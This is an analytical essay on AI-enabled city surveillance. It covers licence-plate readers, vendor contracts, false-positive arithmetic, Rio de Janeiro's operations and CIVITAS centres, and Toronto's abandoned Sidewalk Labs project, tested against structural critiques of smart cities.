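# Surveillance and power in AI-enabled city sensing: the structural critiques, tested on ten cases

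## How a city senses its streets, and who controls each step

A smart city runs its services with networked sensors, data platforms and software. The term also covers the policy programme that promotes such cities, and people use it loosely. *Smart cities*, a review of the ethical debate (Ziosi, Hewitt and colleagues, 2022), found it applied to entire new towns such as Songdo in South Korea, to transport systems in New York and to one neighbourhood in Toronto. Urban sensing, a more precise term, is the automatic collection of data about streets, vehicles and people by fixed or mobile devices.

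Critics of these systems object to corporate control, the state's expanded reach, the unequal burden on poor and racialised residents, the treatment of political questions as engineering problems, and residents' lack of a say. Judging these objections requires some knowledge of what happens between a car passing a sensor and an official acting on the data.

When a car passes through a junction, a device records it and a network carries the record to storage. A model (software trained on examples) turns the picture into something a computer can match, such as a number plate or a written description. Then either an alert goes out or the record stays in storage until somebody searches for it. Finally, an official decides whether to act. A different party can own or run each step.

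### The device

The car may pass a camera that the city bought years ago. *Scaling Traffic Insights with AI and Language Model-Powered Camera Systems* (Zuo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 936 of New York's public traffic cameras, most of them installed long before anyone planned to run AI on them. A city that owns cameras also has to pay for their upkeep, which the same paper puts at over $1 million a year for Seattle's 286 traffic cameras.

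The pole may also belong to a vendor, a company that sells or rents a system to a public body. The American firm Flock Safety rents out licence-plate readers, which are cameras whose software reads number plates and stores them with the time and place. Data can also come from private owners. In Washington State, the City of Everett's contract with Flock lets its police request direct access to plate readers owned by neighbourhoods, schools and businesses.

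A sensor that a city has bought can look identical on the street to one it subscribes to. Flock Safety's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) show how much control a subscription leaves with the vendor.

| | City buys the camera | City subscribes on Flock Safety's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Title to the hardware | City | Vendor |
| Choice of site | City decides | Vendor advises and may veto a site; later moves cost a fee |
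| Software updates | City can usually refuse or postpone one | Vendor makes any update it deems necessary or useful |
| End of the contract | Camera stays on its pole | Vendor takes the camera away |

A subscriber may not move, adjust or tamper with the equipment, and the contract renews automatically unless either side gives thirty days' notice. The arrangement appeals to small towns because the bill is predictable and they need no maintenance crew. The City of Centerville's *A Resolution Authorizing and Directing the City Manager* (2024) lists the Ohio city's price as $32,500 a year for five years, or $162,500 in all. According to the City of Franklin's *Legislative Cover Memo* (2024), that Ohio town could keep its 12 cameras for $2,500 each a year if it signed for five years. Without that commitment, it would pay $3,000 each, or $6,000 more a year in total.

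Many arrangements fall between the two. Berkeley, California, planned to run 16 city-owned fixed cameras on Flock's software platform. Owning the cameras gives a city fairly little control in such an arrangement, because the useful part of the system comes later in the chain.

### The network and the store

Zuo and colleagues explain that for a long time agencies did not keep most traffic video because of privacy, the cost of storage and the lack of software to process it. Once software can read the footage, agencies have a reason to keep it.

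How much that matters depends on what data the operator combines. *CityOS* (Cavicchioli, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a design for a privacy-protecting street-sensor system, distinguishes three levels of data use. Immediate uses, such as warning a pedestrian about a turning car, need no record afterwards. Counts at one junction over months build up a picture of the people who use it. Linking data between junctions can reconstruct a person's movements, which the designers rate as the greatest risk. Sending every feed to a central store serves all three purposes, so developers do it by default, and the choice is hard to reverse once entrenched. The paper compares this to web advertising, where firms built cross-site tracking because browsers offered no other way to measure whether an advert worked.

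Their alternative processes the video at the junction. A safety application reads the live feed inside a temporary software container and retains nothing. A traffic dashboard gets hourly counts with enough random noise added to hide any one person's presence. For journeys across the city, people's phones contribute encrypted reports, which the system releases only in aggregate. The team built a prototype and five applications. The design assumes that a single operator running many junctions will not exchange data outside the system, and it does not address broad government surveillance. It therefore protects well against operators who carelessly keep too much data, but poorly against a police department that wants records of people's journeys.

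When a city subscribes to a system, the vendor usually stores the data in rented cloud space. Under Flock's terms, the customer owns the footage and Flock may not sell it. Flock has a perpetual right to use anonymised data drawn from the footage, including to train machine-learning systems. It may also disclose footage when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, for instance to deal with a security problem or an emergency.

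The contract defines anonymised data as data from which nobody can identify a person, even indirectly. The dispute is whether plate scans can meet that definition. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board, the city's police oversight body, argued in *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) that plates combined with places and times are easy to re-identify. Cavicchioli and colleagues similarly distrust anonymisation because gait, body shape, clothing or a pattern of movement can identify a person even when faces are blurred.

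### The model

A plate reader's model only turns a picture of characters into text. An object detector does a wider job, but it finds only the categories that somebody chose in advance. Zuo and colleagues trained theirs to find people, bicycles, cars, trucks and buses. They ran it on 9.1 million snapshots, far too many for staff to look through, from the first four months of 2024 and of 2025, before and after New York began charging drivers to enter lower Manhattan. Weekday car density inside the charging zone fell by 9 per cent.

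Language models have removed the fixed list. A good example is Perca, Sante and colleagues (2026), in *UrbanClipAtlas*, who built a system for searching street video in plain English and tried it on about eight hours of footage from three intersections in Brooklyn. The method has four stages:

1. Software cuts each video into 30-second clips that overlap by five seconds, so an hour of footage becomes 144 clips.
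2. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, writes a description of each clip.
3. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. When an analyst types a question, the system converts it the same way, ranks the clips by closeness, and passes the best match to a language model that writes an answer.

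The answer takes six or seven seconds. A detector then draws boxes around the people and vehicles mentioned, so the analyst can check the text against the picture. Commercial models from Google and OpenAI wrote the descriptions and answers, which adds two more companies to the chain.

The researchers wanted to study near misses between cyclists and cars, and their footage had faces and number plates blurred. But the road-safety focus comes from a prompt and a fixed vocabulary of traffic terms, and an operator with other interests could write different ones. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a Financial Times report that older systems offered a few dozen preset searches, while intelligence officers can now look for two men handing over a bag, or a vehicle with a fresh coat of paint. A European official told the newspaper, "We are able to look for behaviour,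 not objects". According to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, local police departments in the US have already used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to search for people by description, such as a heavy-set man in a black and white hat, and some of the searches named a race.

These models make mistakes that are hard to spot in fluent prose. Perca and colleagues list three kinds: the text mentions something the detector cannot find in the picture, attributes an action to the wrong person or vehicle, or labels an ambiguous moment as a conflict. They advise analysts to treat each description as a hypothesis, and they report two case studies and no error rate. One case is a little unsettling because a leading question prompted the system to report an offence. Asked about large vehicles blocking the intersection, the system described a bus that turned without obstructing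 anyone. Asked whether any pedestrian was exploiting the bus "to act imprudently", it reported two cyclists crossing illegally on a red light, behind a different bus.

Zuo and colleagues did measure errors, though in an easier task. They gave Gemini 1.5, an older Google model, tables of traffic counts and asked for a summary. With a simple instruction, 86 per cent of its claims were unsupported by the tables; with the best of four sets of instructions, 67 per cent still were. Current models are much stronger, so these figures don't reliably show what a city would get today, but they are a good reason to ask any vendor for its own system's rate of unsupported claims.

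### The alert, the search result and the official

An alert requires a watchlist of plates or faces and triggers a warning when a camera detects one of them. A search requires only a query. If the system ranks clips by how closely they match the query, some clip will come first even if the event never happened. Newer products also suggest suspects on their own. *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025), an American Civil Liberties Union article, describes software that flags a driver's pattern of movement to police as suspicious.

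Any of these can produce a false positive, a person or event that the system wrongly flags. How often this happens depends on the error rate and on the base rate, the share of cases that are what the system is meant to detect. People tend to forget the base rate, though it can outweigh every other factor.

In a hypothetical week, a city's plate readers make a million scans, including 100 of cars on the watchlist. The software flags every listed car, but it also wrongly flags one in every thousand scans of cars not on the list. That produces 100 correct alerts and, from the other 999,900 scans, about 1,000 false ones. About ten out of eleven alerts are therefore for the wrong car, even though the vendor can truthfully advertise 99.9 per cent accuracy on unlisted cars.

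In general, if p is the base rate, s the share of real targets that the system catches and f the share of innocent cases that it flags, the proportion of alerts that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). Cutting the invented error rate tenfold, to one in ten thousand, would still leave half the alerts wrong. Raising the base rate, so that 1,000 of the million scans were of listed cars, would have the same effect without any change to the software.

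The effect of false alerts on people depends on the last step. An officer who compares the photograph with the list before pulling anyone over will discard most misread plates in seconds. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that Flock's search screen displays warnings about possible mistakes, which help if officers heed them. A flag for suspicious driving is harder to check because there is no plate to reread and no agreed definition of suspicious driving.

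The official who acts also carries most of the formal responsibility. The Berkeley board found that the police department's policies set penalties for misuse by staff but none that are enforceable against the vendor, whose contract caps its liability at a year's fees, roughly $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme.

### Errors and structure

Errors can be addressed technically, at least in principle, by training a better model, checking each alert or publishing the false-positive rate. A structural critique is an argument that harm comes from who owns, funds, controls and is exposed to a system, and would remain if its errors were fixed. One can tell the two kinds of complaint apart by imagining a plate reader that never misreads a plate. The thousand drivers would no longer be wrongly flagged, but the city would still have a record of where every other driver went, a company would still hold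 it, and police would still decide which streets to watch. Critics may even consider a perfect reader worse, because nobody could dismiss its record as unreliable.

Structural critiques repeatedly raise function creep, which means using a system for purposes other than the one it was approved for. It doesn't require a new device. The ACLU reports that Flock has announced its plate readers will also supply live video and 15-second clips, so a software change can turn a camera that a council approved for reading plates into a general surveillance camera. In Berkeley, a proposed policy revision deleted a ban on integrating the city's fixed cameras with other systems, and the board objected that this would let plate readers, cameras and drones merge without a fresh assessment of the whole. Some new uses are benign. Most people would be glad that New York's traffic cameras helped measure the effect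 of a road charge, but critics object that nobody had to ask permission for the new use.

Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier because leaving would mean losing data, equipment or working services. The Berkeley board conceded that putting everything with one company would probably bring operational benefits, but it worried that leaving later would require new hardware, retraining, rewritten policies and the transfer of years of data. The board also complained that the city could not leave at will. Unless the vendor became insolvent, the city would have to prove a material breach that the company then failed to fix within thirty days. Flock's published terms are a little more generous, since a customer may also leave on thirty days' notice if its council stops funding the contract. Cities can and do leave, and the same board counted at least 42 jurisdictions that had ended or paused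 Flock contracts. Leaving is easier for a city with few cameras than for one whose patrols, video and drones all run on the same screen.

Cities also sense residents through records such as benefit claims, addresses, household details and past dealings with officials. Policing is already merging records with street sensing. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, a Flock tool can connect vehicle scans with case files, arrest records, emergency-call logs and commercial identity databases. In welfare scoring, which needs no cameras, a claimant fills in a form, a database stores it, a model turns it into a risk score, and a caseworker decides whom to investigate. The same questions arise about who owns the model and who can inspect it. Because most people who claim welfare are not committing fraud, even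 a fairly accurate model can also wrongly flag many of them.

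## Rio de Janeiro: the operations centre and the first critics of the smart city

In April 2010, heavy rain caused floods and hundreds of landslides in the state of Rio de Janeiro. *The maintenance of urban circulation*, Luque-Ayala and Marvin's field study of how the city of Rio responded, reports that more than 200 people died and 15,000 families lost their homes. *A Invenção da cidade inteligente Rio* puts the deaths above 300. The mayor, Eduardo Paes, asked IBM to help design a centre from which the city could respond faster to the next disaster, and the Centro de Operações Rio (Rio Operations Centre) opened in 2011.

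The floods were one of several motives for the centre. Rio was about to host the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics, and multinational companies wanted partnerships with a city hall that had the world's attention. IBM had smart-city projects to sell, and the city wanted departments that rarely cooperated to work in the same room.

### What the centre joined together

Each agency kept its own control room, software and procedures, and sent staff to work in a shared control room. By 2014 more than 400 people worked there in shifts around the clock. They represented 32 municipal agencies, some state bodies and 12 private concessions (firms that run a public service under licence, such as the bus companies and the electricity supplier Light).

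They watched pictures from over 800 cameras and a digital map built on Google software. The map showed the weather, public transport, power cuts, waste trucks and the position of every municipal guard. A weather radar and more than 130 rain gauges supplied data to the forecasters. From 2013 the navigation app Waze passed on over 750,000 alerts a day from drivers, and the city gave Waze its road closures in return.

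Much of the integration was low-tech. Three times a day the agencies met for 15 minutes to report incidents and what they were doing about them. Coordinators the centre had hired from airports and airlines chased the slow agencies. Most of the daily work was traffic, but the same people used the same screens to handle emergencies. When forecasters predicted hours of rain in April 2014, the centre declared a state of alert and television reporters broadcast from a gallery above the control room. Officials debated for hours whether to order an evacuation and decided against it because they worried about the centre's credibility with the public.

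### From traffic to policing

Brazil's constitution gives policing to the state and federal governments, so the operations centre had only minor police functions in 2014. For the World Cup, the state and federal governments built a separate control room for the police and armed forces, which exchanged information with the city's operations centre. Luque-Ayala and Marvin concluded that coercion and surveillance were the wrong terms for what the city's centre did.

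That conclusion is out of date. The Military Police, the state's uniformed force, now has a permanent place at the centre's operations desk, according to *Urban resilience in major events*, a study of the 2024 G20 summit that relies heavily on the centre's own records. For the summit, the army, the navy and the national intelligence agency also sent staff, and the centre used more than 4,000 cameras.

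The bigger change came in June 2024, when the city created CIVITAS, a separate intelligence and surveillance centre that supports the police. CIVITAS began with cameras the city already had. Rio City Hall's *Rio de Janeiro City Hall and CIVITAS expand integration* (2026) gives 6,864 as the starting number, though the city's Portuguese-language site, Prefeitura do Rio (2026), gives 5,300. By June 2026 it had 12,857 cameras, with some in every neighbourhood, and they had logged 4.2 billion passing vehicles.

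Prefeitura do Rio's *Rio ganha novas câmeras inteligentes com tecnologia de busca criminal* (2025) describes new "supercameras" that, besides reading plates, let an analyst search recorded video by clothing, vehicle type, colour or direction of travel. A platform called IRIS connects the tools, stores patterns that officials associate with particular crimes, and can send a live alert when, for instance, someone rides a motorbike along a pavement. The city wants 20,000 cameras by 2028, including 15,000 supercameras.

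Face recognition was still in testing in October 2025. Correio do Brasil's *Prefeitura do Rio une Light, 99 e empresa de câmeras contra crimes* (2026) reports that about 3,200 cameras have face-recognition and plate-reading features, but this does not prove that the features are in live use. The programme is also behind on its camera gantries over main roads. *Rio terá 56 pórticos para monitorar veículos até 2028* (Barbosa, 2026) reports that Rio City Hall planned 16 by the end of 2026, but the third went up only in September.

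### What the first critics objected to

Critics were attacking the smart-city label by 2008, before Rio had its centre. They complained that nobody had defined it precisely and that cities used it to congratulate themselves. They suspected that it described a high-tech version of the "entrepreneurial city", which competes for investment as a firm would. The label also made a contested kind of development sound like progress, which drew attention away from the problems of the people that development left behind. The critics proposed starting from residents' skills and communities, with technology as a support.

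IBM's Smarter Cities campaign, which promoted the company's technology and advice to city governments, gave the critics a concrete target. IBM registered "smarter cities" as a trademark in November 2011. In *Smart cities as corporate storytelling*, Söderström, Paasche and Klauser (2014) described the campaign as a story whose commercial purpose was to make IBM an "obligatory passage point", a party everyone else has to go through. The story drew on two old ideas, that a city is a system of connected systems and that a better city can be designed. If a city's troubles come from systems that don't share data, whoever connects the data becomes indispensable. That premise is only partly true. Some urban troubles come from poor coordination, as Rio's did in 2010, but others come from low wages or from decisions about who may build where, and a data platform doesn't address those.

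Other critics looked at government itself. The geographer Rob Kitchin wrote of the "real-time city", where sensors report events as they happen, and worried about what officials would do with such a view. Kitchin, Coletta and colleagues (2018), in *Creating smart cities*, later drew up a list of perils from the critical literature. On this account, smart-city programmes

- treat the city as a machine that experts can steer, and prefer technical fixes to political ones;
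- apply the same product to places with different histories;
- present technology as neutral when it carries its makers' values;
- hand services to companies that run them for profit and may lock the city in;
- favour vested interests and reinforce inequality;
- extend surveillance, profiling and the sorting of people into groups;
- leave essential services open to bugs and hackers.

Alberto Vanolo's term "smartmentality" adapts the philosopher Michel Foucault's "governmentality", the art of governing people by shaping how they govern themselves. Vanolo argued that smartness works as a standard of good behaviour that nobody voted for. A city that fails to meet it looks backward, and a resident who will not take part looks irresponsible.

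Jathan Sadowski and Frank Pasquale emphasised control, which they saw as a spectrum from monitoring people's bodies to automated policing. Kitchin and colleagues also summarise Sadowski's economic explanation, in which austerity pushes cities towards anything that promises more service for less money, and companies want the data that the systems collect. Later writers discuss this interest in data as surveillance capitalism.

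Five claims recur in this literature, and each can fail.

| Claim | What critics assert | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate control | Vendors gain a lasting hold on services, or define the problems that the city tries to solve | The city sets the aims and can change supplier at a bearable cost |
| State reach | Police and officials can know more about people and act on it for purposes nobody approved | Limits on use exist and hold |
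| Unequal burden | Poor and racialised residents get more of the watching and the errors, and less of the benefit | Exposure, errors and benefits fall evenly |
| Politics treated as engineering | Officials present choices about who gains and loses as technical matters | Officials argue those choices out in public |
| Residents without a say | People supply data and receive services but cannot change or refuse the system | Residents have altered or stopped a system |

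### The claims in Rio

Luque-Ayala and Marvin did their fieldwork in April and May 2014. They interviewed managers and people from organisations involved in the centre, visited the centre and studied its television coverage. They did not set out to record how the public responded, which matters for two of the claims.

The critics are most useful on how the centre treated political questions as engineering problems. During protests against the World Cup, its director told the Guardian that staff did not want to judge whether the demonstrators were right, and that their job was to "keep the city flowing around the interruption". The director of operations described Rio as "a building with six million inhabitants". The two geographers took this to mean running the city like a logistics company, without questioning who owns what or whom the arrangement serves.

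The criticism is easy to answer for marches, because somebody has to send the buses round them and most people would rather that person had no opinion of the marchers. It is stronger on floods. A siren may save the lives of a family on a dangerous hillside, but whether the city should drain the slope or rehouse the family is a question about money and land that the people in a control room can't settle. Luque-Ayala and Marvin ask whether the spectacle of constant response helps the city avoid such work, but they leave the question open, and their interviews could not have answered it.

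The centre was unusually open to view. Journalists had 14 desks overlooking the control room and access to its cameras, and few operators of police cameras allow anything similar. But this openness did not in itself give residents a say in decisions. The city's head of digital technologies said that Waze had taken Rio from 650 official cameras to more than a million, counting each user as a camera. Luque-Ayala and Marvin conclude that such a resident becomes an "operational component" of the infrastructure rather than a political subject. The interviews establish the role that managers intended for residents, but violence and security dominate local elections in Rio, so many voters may have wanted the system they got.

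The claim of corporate control has less support. IBM helped to conceive the centre and its map used Google's software, but the agencies kept their own systems and city officials ran the centre. The corporate influence that the field study found was in its methods, since managers and techniques came from aviation and logistics. This influence is subtler than lock-in and harder to measure.

Companies have since gained more from the arrangement. Under agreements of August 2026, Light receives live street video from the operations centre. In return, it tells the city where and when thieves take its cables, and where organised crime's control of an area makes it hard for Light's crews to work. The ride-hailing company 99 provides anonymised data on about 500,000 trips and deliveries a day, and the authorities can ask it for specific records in an investigation. Gabriel, a security firm, provides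 footage from its cameras, about 11,000 in all, on request. In November the operations centre also agreed to test two companies' monitoring platforms, one of which measures how crowded the beaches are. Correio do Brasil's *Rio testa tecnologia para medir lotação nas praias* (2026) notes that the city had not published the work plans, though a later purchase would have to follow public procurement rules.

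The answer on state reach has changed more over time than the answer on any other claim. In 2014 it would have been wrong to call the centre a police tool. Twelve years later, police use cameras in their investigations that the city installed before CIVITAS existed, many of them to watch traffic. This is function creep on a large scale, although the city did it openly and for its own reasons. Paes, who was mayor again when the supercameras arrived, presented them as a way for the city to help the state fight crime. The police and prosecutors must make a formal request for the data that companies share.

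The alerts have no such check. Since June 2026 the federal highway police have received them automatically, and City Hall advertises that the exchange works "without human intervention". It also says that CIVITAS has supported more than 5,200 cases. That figure shows that investigators use the system heavily, but it doesn't show how many of those cases CIVITAS helped to solve or how many alerts identified the wrong vehicle.

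The evidence on unequal burden is limited and mixed. By 2014 the city had put warning sirens in 101 communities at risk, and many of the places prone to landslides are favelas, the poor settlements that cover much of Rio's steep ground, so the sirens were a benefit aimed at poor residents. But the centre did not monitor the city's troubled sewers or the new cable cars in some favelas. The new cameras raise the opposite concern, that poor districts will be watched too much. Prefeitura do Rio (2025) says that the city agreed the criteria for camera sites with the security forces, and that these included crime hot spots and areas with high demand for police reinforcement. Maps of recorded crime partly reflect where police have already been looking, so there is reason to expect heavier surveillance of poor districts, though nobody has yet shown it with a count of cameras by neighbourhood.

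### Replies to the critics

Some of the sharpest replies to the critics came from scholars who shared their worries. Taylor Shelton, Matthew Zook and Alan Wiig urged colleagues to study the "actually existing smart city". They argued that too much of the critique rested on new towns such as Songdo, when most cities add sensors and software piecemeal to what they already have, with effects that depend on local budgets and politics. Their advice suits Rio, where a critic who had read only IBM's publicity would have expected a company to run the city and missed the municipal government's own turn to policing.

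Kitchin (2014), in *Making sense of smart cities*, listed four weaknesses in the critical research: little history of how the idea arose, reliance on the same few famous examples, a shortage of detailed and comparative case studies, and weak engagement with the people who build and run the systems. Kitchin and colleagues later added that critics offered little practical, legal or technical advice on how to address their own objections.

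They had some evidence of the gap. In 2015 Kitchin interviewed 42 people involved in Dublin's smart-city work, who raised more than 60 difficulties. Nearly all were practical, such as staffing, procurement, funding and coordination. Most of the interviewees had a professional stake in the programme, so they were likely to talk more about procurement than about power. The list did include surveillance, privatisation and the exclusion of citizens, and some of the practical difficulties are also structural problems, since a vendor can more easily lock in a city that has no staff who understand its contracts.

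Sadowski went beyond objections and proposed a "Digital Deal", modelled on the American New Deal of the 1930s, that would give citizens a role in planning, protect them from excessive data collection and direct the gains towards a fairer city. It is still closer to a set of aims than to a plan a council could adopt. Councils that want to act on the critique need rules about contracts, data and votes.

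### From smart cities to AI urbanism

The first critics of the smart city wrote about systems that mostly counted things and showed the results to officials. *The rise of AI urbanism in post-smart cities* (Cugurullo, Caprotti and colleagues, 2023) argues that artificial intelligence makes a different kind of city, and compares it with the smart city under nine headings, four of which bear directly on sensing.

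An AI system interprets its data, for example by labelling a person suspicious or predicting that a junction will jam, whereas a smart meter or traffic counter only produces a number. It can also choose among actions, unlike older automation such as a driverless train, which repeats what its programmers specified. A "city brain", a platform that manages traffic and other services together, makes some decisions itself instead of only informing officials as a city dashboard does. AI systems also increasingly predict what will happen, while older sensing describes the present. When officials act on a prediction, they change what happens next, which creates a risk of feedback loops, in which a system's output changes the data from which it later learns.

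This leads the authors to worry about autonomy, which they call a zero-sum game in which a machine's gain is some person's loss. They imagine an "autonomous city" where AI systems perform social and managerial functions unsupervised, and they expect it to give corporations more power in the West and the state more power in China.

The shift from counting to accounts is real, and Rio's search by description is an example of it. The zero-sum argument is less convincing. The example given for it is software from the American company Palantir that names likely offenders, but police officers interpret the result and act on it. Rio announced that it will program its supercameras' functions according to each region's priorities and the needs of the security forces and the courts. A motorbike on a pavement triggers an alert because somebody decided it should. The software has taken over some of the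 watching, and the officials who choose the patterns can now watch far more people than before.

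## Toronto: a technology company plans a city district

Rio's city hall ran its own operations centre and bought in the technology, whereas in Toronto a technology company offered to plan a whole district and write some of the rules for living there. The company was Sidewalk Labs, a New York subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, and the site was Quayside, 12 acres of former industrial land on the city's eastern waterfront. The district was never built, but the dispute over it left an unusually full public record of what the company and a public body had agreed.

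Sidewalk's partner was Waterfront Toronto, a corporation that the governments of Canada, Ontario and Toronto created in 2001 to redevelop the lakeshore. Each government appoints four directors, according to *Affidavit of Michael Bryant* (Bryant, 2019), a statement for a lawsuit against the corporation. Residents thought well of the corporation's parks and consultations. It was short of money because its government funding was due to run out in 2020/21.

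### A secret agreement and its successor

*Urbanism Under Google*, by the law professors Goodman and Powles (2019), reports that Waterfront Toronto first contacted Sidewalk about Quayside in June 2016, almost nine months before it asked for bids in March 2017. Bidders had six weeks to respond. The winner was to "create the required governance constructs" for the new district, including legal frameworks for privacy and data sharing, so Waterfront Toronto, a public body, was asking a supplier to help write the rules that supplier would work under.

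Sidewalk's bid had attractions. It proposed timber towers, self-driving transport and underground utility channels, and promised to move Google's Canadian headquarters to the waterfront. By late 2018 the company was also offering to make 40 per cent of the site below-market housing.

The two parties signed a Framework Agreement on 16 October 2017, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the partnership the next day. Ontario's auditor general later found that Waterfront Toronto's board had only days to consider the agreement. Waterfront Toronto published a four-page summary on 1 November and kept the full 29 pages confidential. Residents could not force it to release the full text because Ontario's freedom-of-information law did not cover the corporation. The one city councillor who had read the agreement, as a board member, told fellow councillors that they would like to know more about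 it. An article for the Centre for Free Expression (2018) complained that Waterfront Toronto let Sidewalk run the public meetings and avoided difficult questions.

The Framework Agreement became public on 31 July 2018, the day a second contract replaced it. Waterfront Toronto's *Plan Development Agreement* (2020) contains that second contract, a later amendment and the notice that ended it. Sidewalk agreed to spend up to US$50 million preparing a "Master Innovation and Development Plan". It acquired no land, and either party could reject the finished plan for any reason. Waterfront Toronto could also make its approval conditional on approval by the three governments.

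The budget set aside US$11.2 million for communications and engagement, partly to "ensure support" for the plan among important groups in Toronto. Legal, regulatory and policy work got US$2.7 million.

The contract also shows how much land the project covered, which had confused people for months. Waterfront Toronto announced the contract as an agreement to create a plan "focused on Quayside", but its definitions made the site the entire Designated Waterfront Area, which Waterfront Toronto had been set up to redevelop, and provided for "plans at scale" beyond Quayside. The wider area included the Port Lands next door, where the three governments had committed C$1.25 billion to flood protection that would make the land fit to build on.

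### The master plan and the retreat

In February 2019 the Toronto Star reported on leaked plans for this larger territory. Sidewalk wanted to help finance a light-rail line in return for a share of property taxes, developers' fees and the rise in land values across the eastern waterfront. On 24 June it published the master plan, more than 1,500 pages long, for a 190-acre "IDEA District". Flynn and Valverde (2019), in *Where The Sidewalk Ends*, note that Sidewalk also proposed replacing Waterfront Toronto with a more powerful body.

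The parties amended their contract in July so that it would lapse on 31 October unless they settled a list of basic disagreements. Waterfront Toronto's letter *Plan Development Agreement Threshold Issues* (2019), sent two days before the deadline, and its *Overview of Realignment of MIDP Threshold Issue Resolution* set out what changed.

| Issue | Sidewalk's plan, June 2019 | Terms of October 2019 |
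|---|---|---|
| Land | 190 acres | 12 acres, with fresh approvals needed for any expansion |
| Development of Quayside | Sidewalk as lead developer | Sidewalk works with developers chosen in a public competition led by Waterfront Toronto |
| Oversight | A new "Public Administrator" | Waterfront Toronto and existing public bodies |
| Data | A new "Urban Data Trust" | Existing Canadian law, with personal information kept in Canada |

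The board voted unanimously on 31 October to continue with the 12-acre version, as Roth and McIntyre (2019) reported in *Breaking down the deal between Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto*. A final decision was due by 31 March 2020. The parties evidently extended the deadline, because the contract was still in force on 7 May, when Sidewalk's general counsel emailed a notice of termination. The termination took effect on 17 May.

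### Privatisation, platformisation and domination

Goodman and Powles finished their analysis before the master plan came out, so they worked from the contracts and Sidewalk's 2017 bid. They made three charges.

The critics use "privatisation" to mean that a company takes over public functions such as planning, making rules and enforcing them. The contract supports this charge well. The call for bids had said that the winner would get no exclusive deal, yet the contract barred Waterfront Toronto from pursuing rival proposals anywhere on the site while the agreement lasted. Two other clauses went further. One limited what Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, could recommend to elected councillors, because any implementation plan it sent to the city council for land in the project had to be consistent with what it and Sidewalk expected to agree. The other required Waterfront Toronto to get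 Sidewalk's written consent, which Sidewalk could not unreasonably withhold, before changing certain key contracts, including the memorandum that defined its own relationship with the city.

The purchasing rules raised a similar problem because, once the plan was approved, they let Sidewalk or its affiliates supply "Purposeful Solutions", meaning technology with no suitable alternative on the market. Goodman and Powles feared that Sidewalk would design needs that only an Alphabet company could meet. The contract did say that such cases would be limited exceptions and that the terms had to be fair. Its intellectual property terms provided for compensating the public for the use of the district as a test bed, but Goodman and Powles found nothing about paying for access to public datasets.

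Platformisation means organising a city like a software platform, so that spaces and services become transactions that run on data. Sidewalk proposed a "digital layer" of sensors, networks and software under the whole district and compared it to a phone's operating system. The contract set the goal of unifying urban data "in a single place" where anyone could use it. Goodman and Powles objected that such a system favours whatever demand it can measure immediately. If more people want to play football on a field than want it reseeded, the software will keep allocating the field to football. This is a good objection to a badly designed platform, but they concede that a platform under public control could take wider interests into account. Their stronger complaint is that Sidewalk never made clear who would control its platform.

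The third charge, domination, is that a city becomes so dependent on a company that it cannot govern the company. Sidewalk planned to provide the interface through which other software would read the district's data. If kerbside parking records passed through that interface, the city would need Sidewalk's system to enforce its own parking rules. Goodman and Powles cite Google's fibre broadband business as a warning. Louisville, Kentucky, let the company lay cable in very shallow trenches. Google pulled out of the city in 2019, leaving cracked streets, and paid $3.84 million towards repairs.

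Of the charges, domination has the least support in the contract. The contract gave Sidewalk no streets and no right to operate anything, and its data principles allowed for public ownership of non-personal data, an idea that Barcelona later took much further. The evidence for domination comes from the bid and from Google's behaviour elsewhere, so the charge was only a forecast, though a reasonable one given the company's great wealth.

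### How far the plan was surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard business scholar, gave critics their best-known vocabulary in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). The theory starts from Google's advertising business in the early 2000s and has four steps:

1. A company treats people's experience, such as what they search for or where they go, as free raw material and records it as data.
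2. It needs some of the data to improve its service. Zuboff calls the rest "behavioural surplus".
3. The company uses the surplus to predict what people will do and sells the predictions to other businesses, above all advertisers.
4. Since the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it, competition pushes companies from watching people towards steering them.

On this account, city streets are an obvious next source, because nobody can avoid using them. In 2019 Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook who had turned against the big technology companies, urged the city to abandon the Toronto project and applied the term to it.

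The first step fits the plan well, since sensors would have recorded people who had never signed up. There are traces of the later steps too. Sidewalk's affiliate Replica used phone location data to build an artificial population that moved around a region as the real one did, and Illinois agreed to pay about US$3.6 million for three years of its data. Sidewalk's bid also described an automated building code that "will reward positive behaviors and penalize negative ones".

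The commercial side fits much less well. Sidewalk's chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, first told a reporter that the project was primarily "a real-estate play", though the company later backed away from the phrase. The leaked plans support his description, since the income in them came from land and taxes. In the master plan, Sidewalk promised not to sell personal information or use it for advertising. It also promised not to share such information with other companies, including Alphabet's, without explicit consent. Keeping these promises would have ruled out the most direct way to make the profits in Zuboff's third step.

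Critics had reason to be wary, because the promise did not cover data stripped of identifying details, which can still be valuable for prediction, and because a promise in a plan would have needed a binding contract behind it. Even so, a developer's desire for a share of rising land values, long familiar in city politics, explains more of Sidewalk's proposal than surveillance capitalism does.

### The urban data trust

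A data trust is an independent body that decides who may collect and use data on behalf of others. In October 2018 Sidewalk proposed one for the district, first as a "Civic Data Trust" and later as the Urban Data Trust. It would have controlled what the company called "urban data", meaning data collected in a physical place. This covered

- public spaces, such as a camera or pedestrian counter on a street;
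- private spaces open to the public, such as shops and the lobbies of buildings;
- private spaces that their occupants do not control, such as a rented flat with a thermostat or sensors that the landlord installed.

Data from websites and mobile phones fell outside the definition, which left out the kind of data that Google collects most.

Anyone who wanted to collect or use urban data, including Sidewalk, would have applied to the trust on the same terms. Under the master plan, a board would have decided on the applications. It would have started with five members: an expert in data governance, privacy or intellectual property, and one representative each from the community, the public sector, universities and Canadian business.

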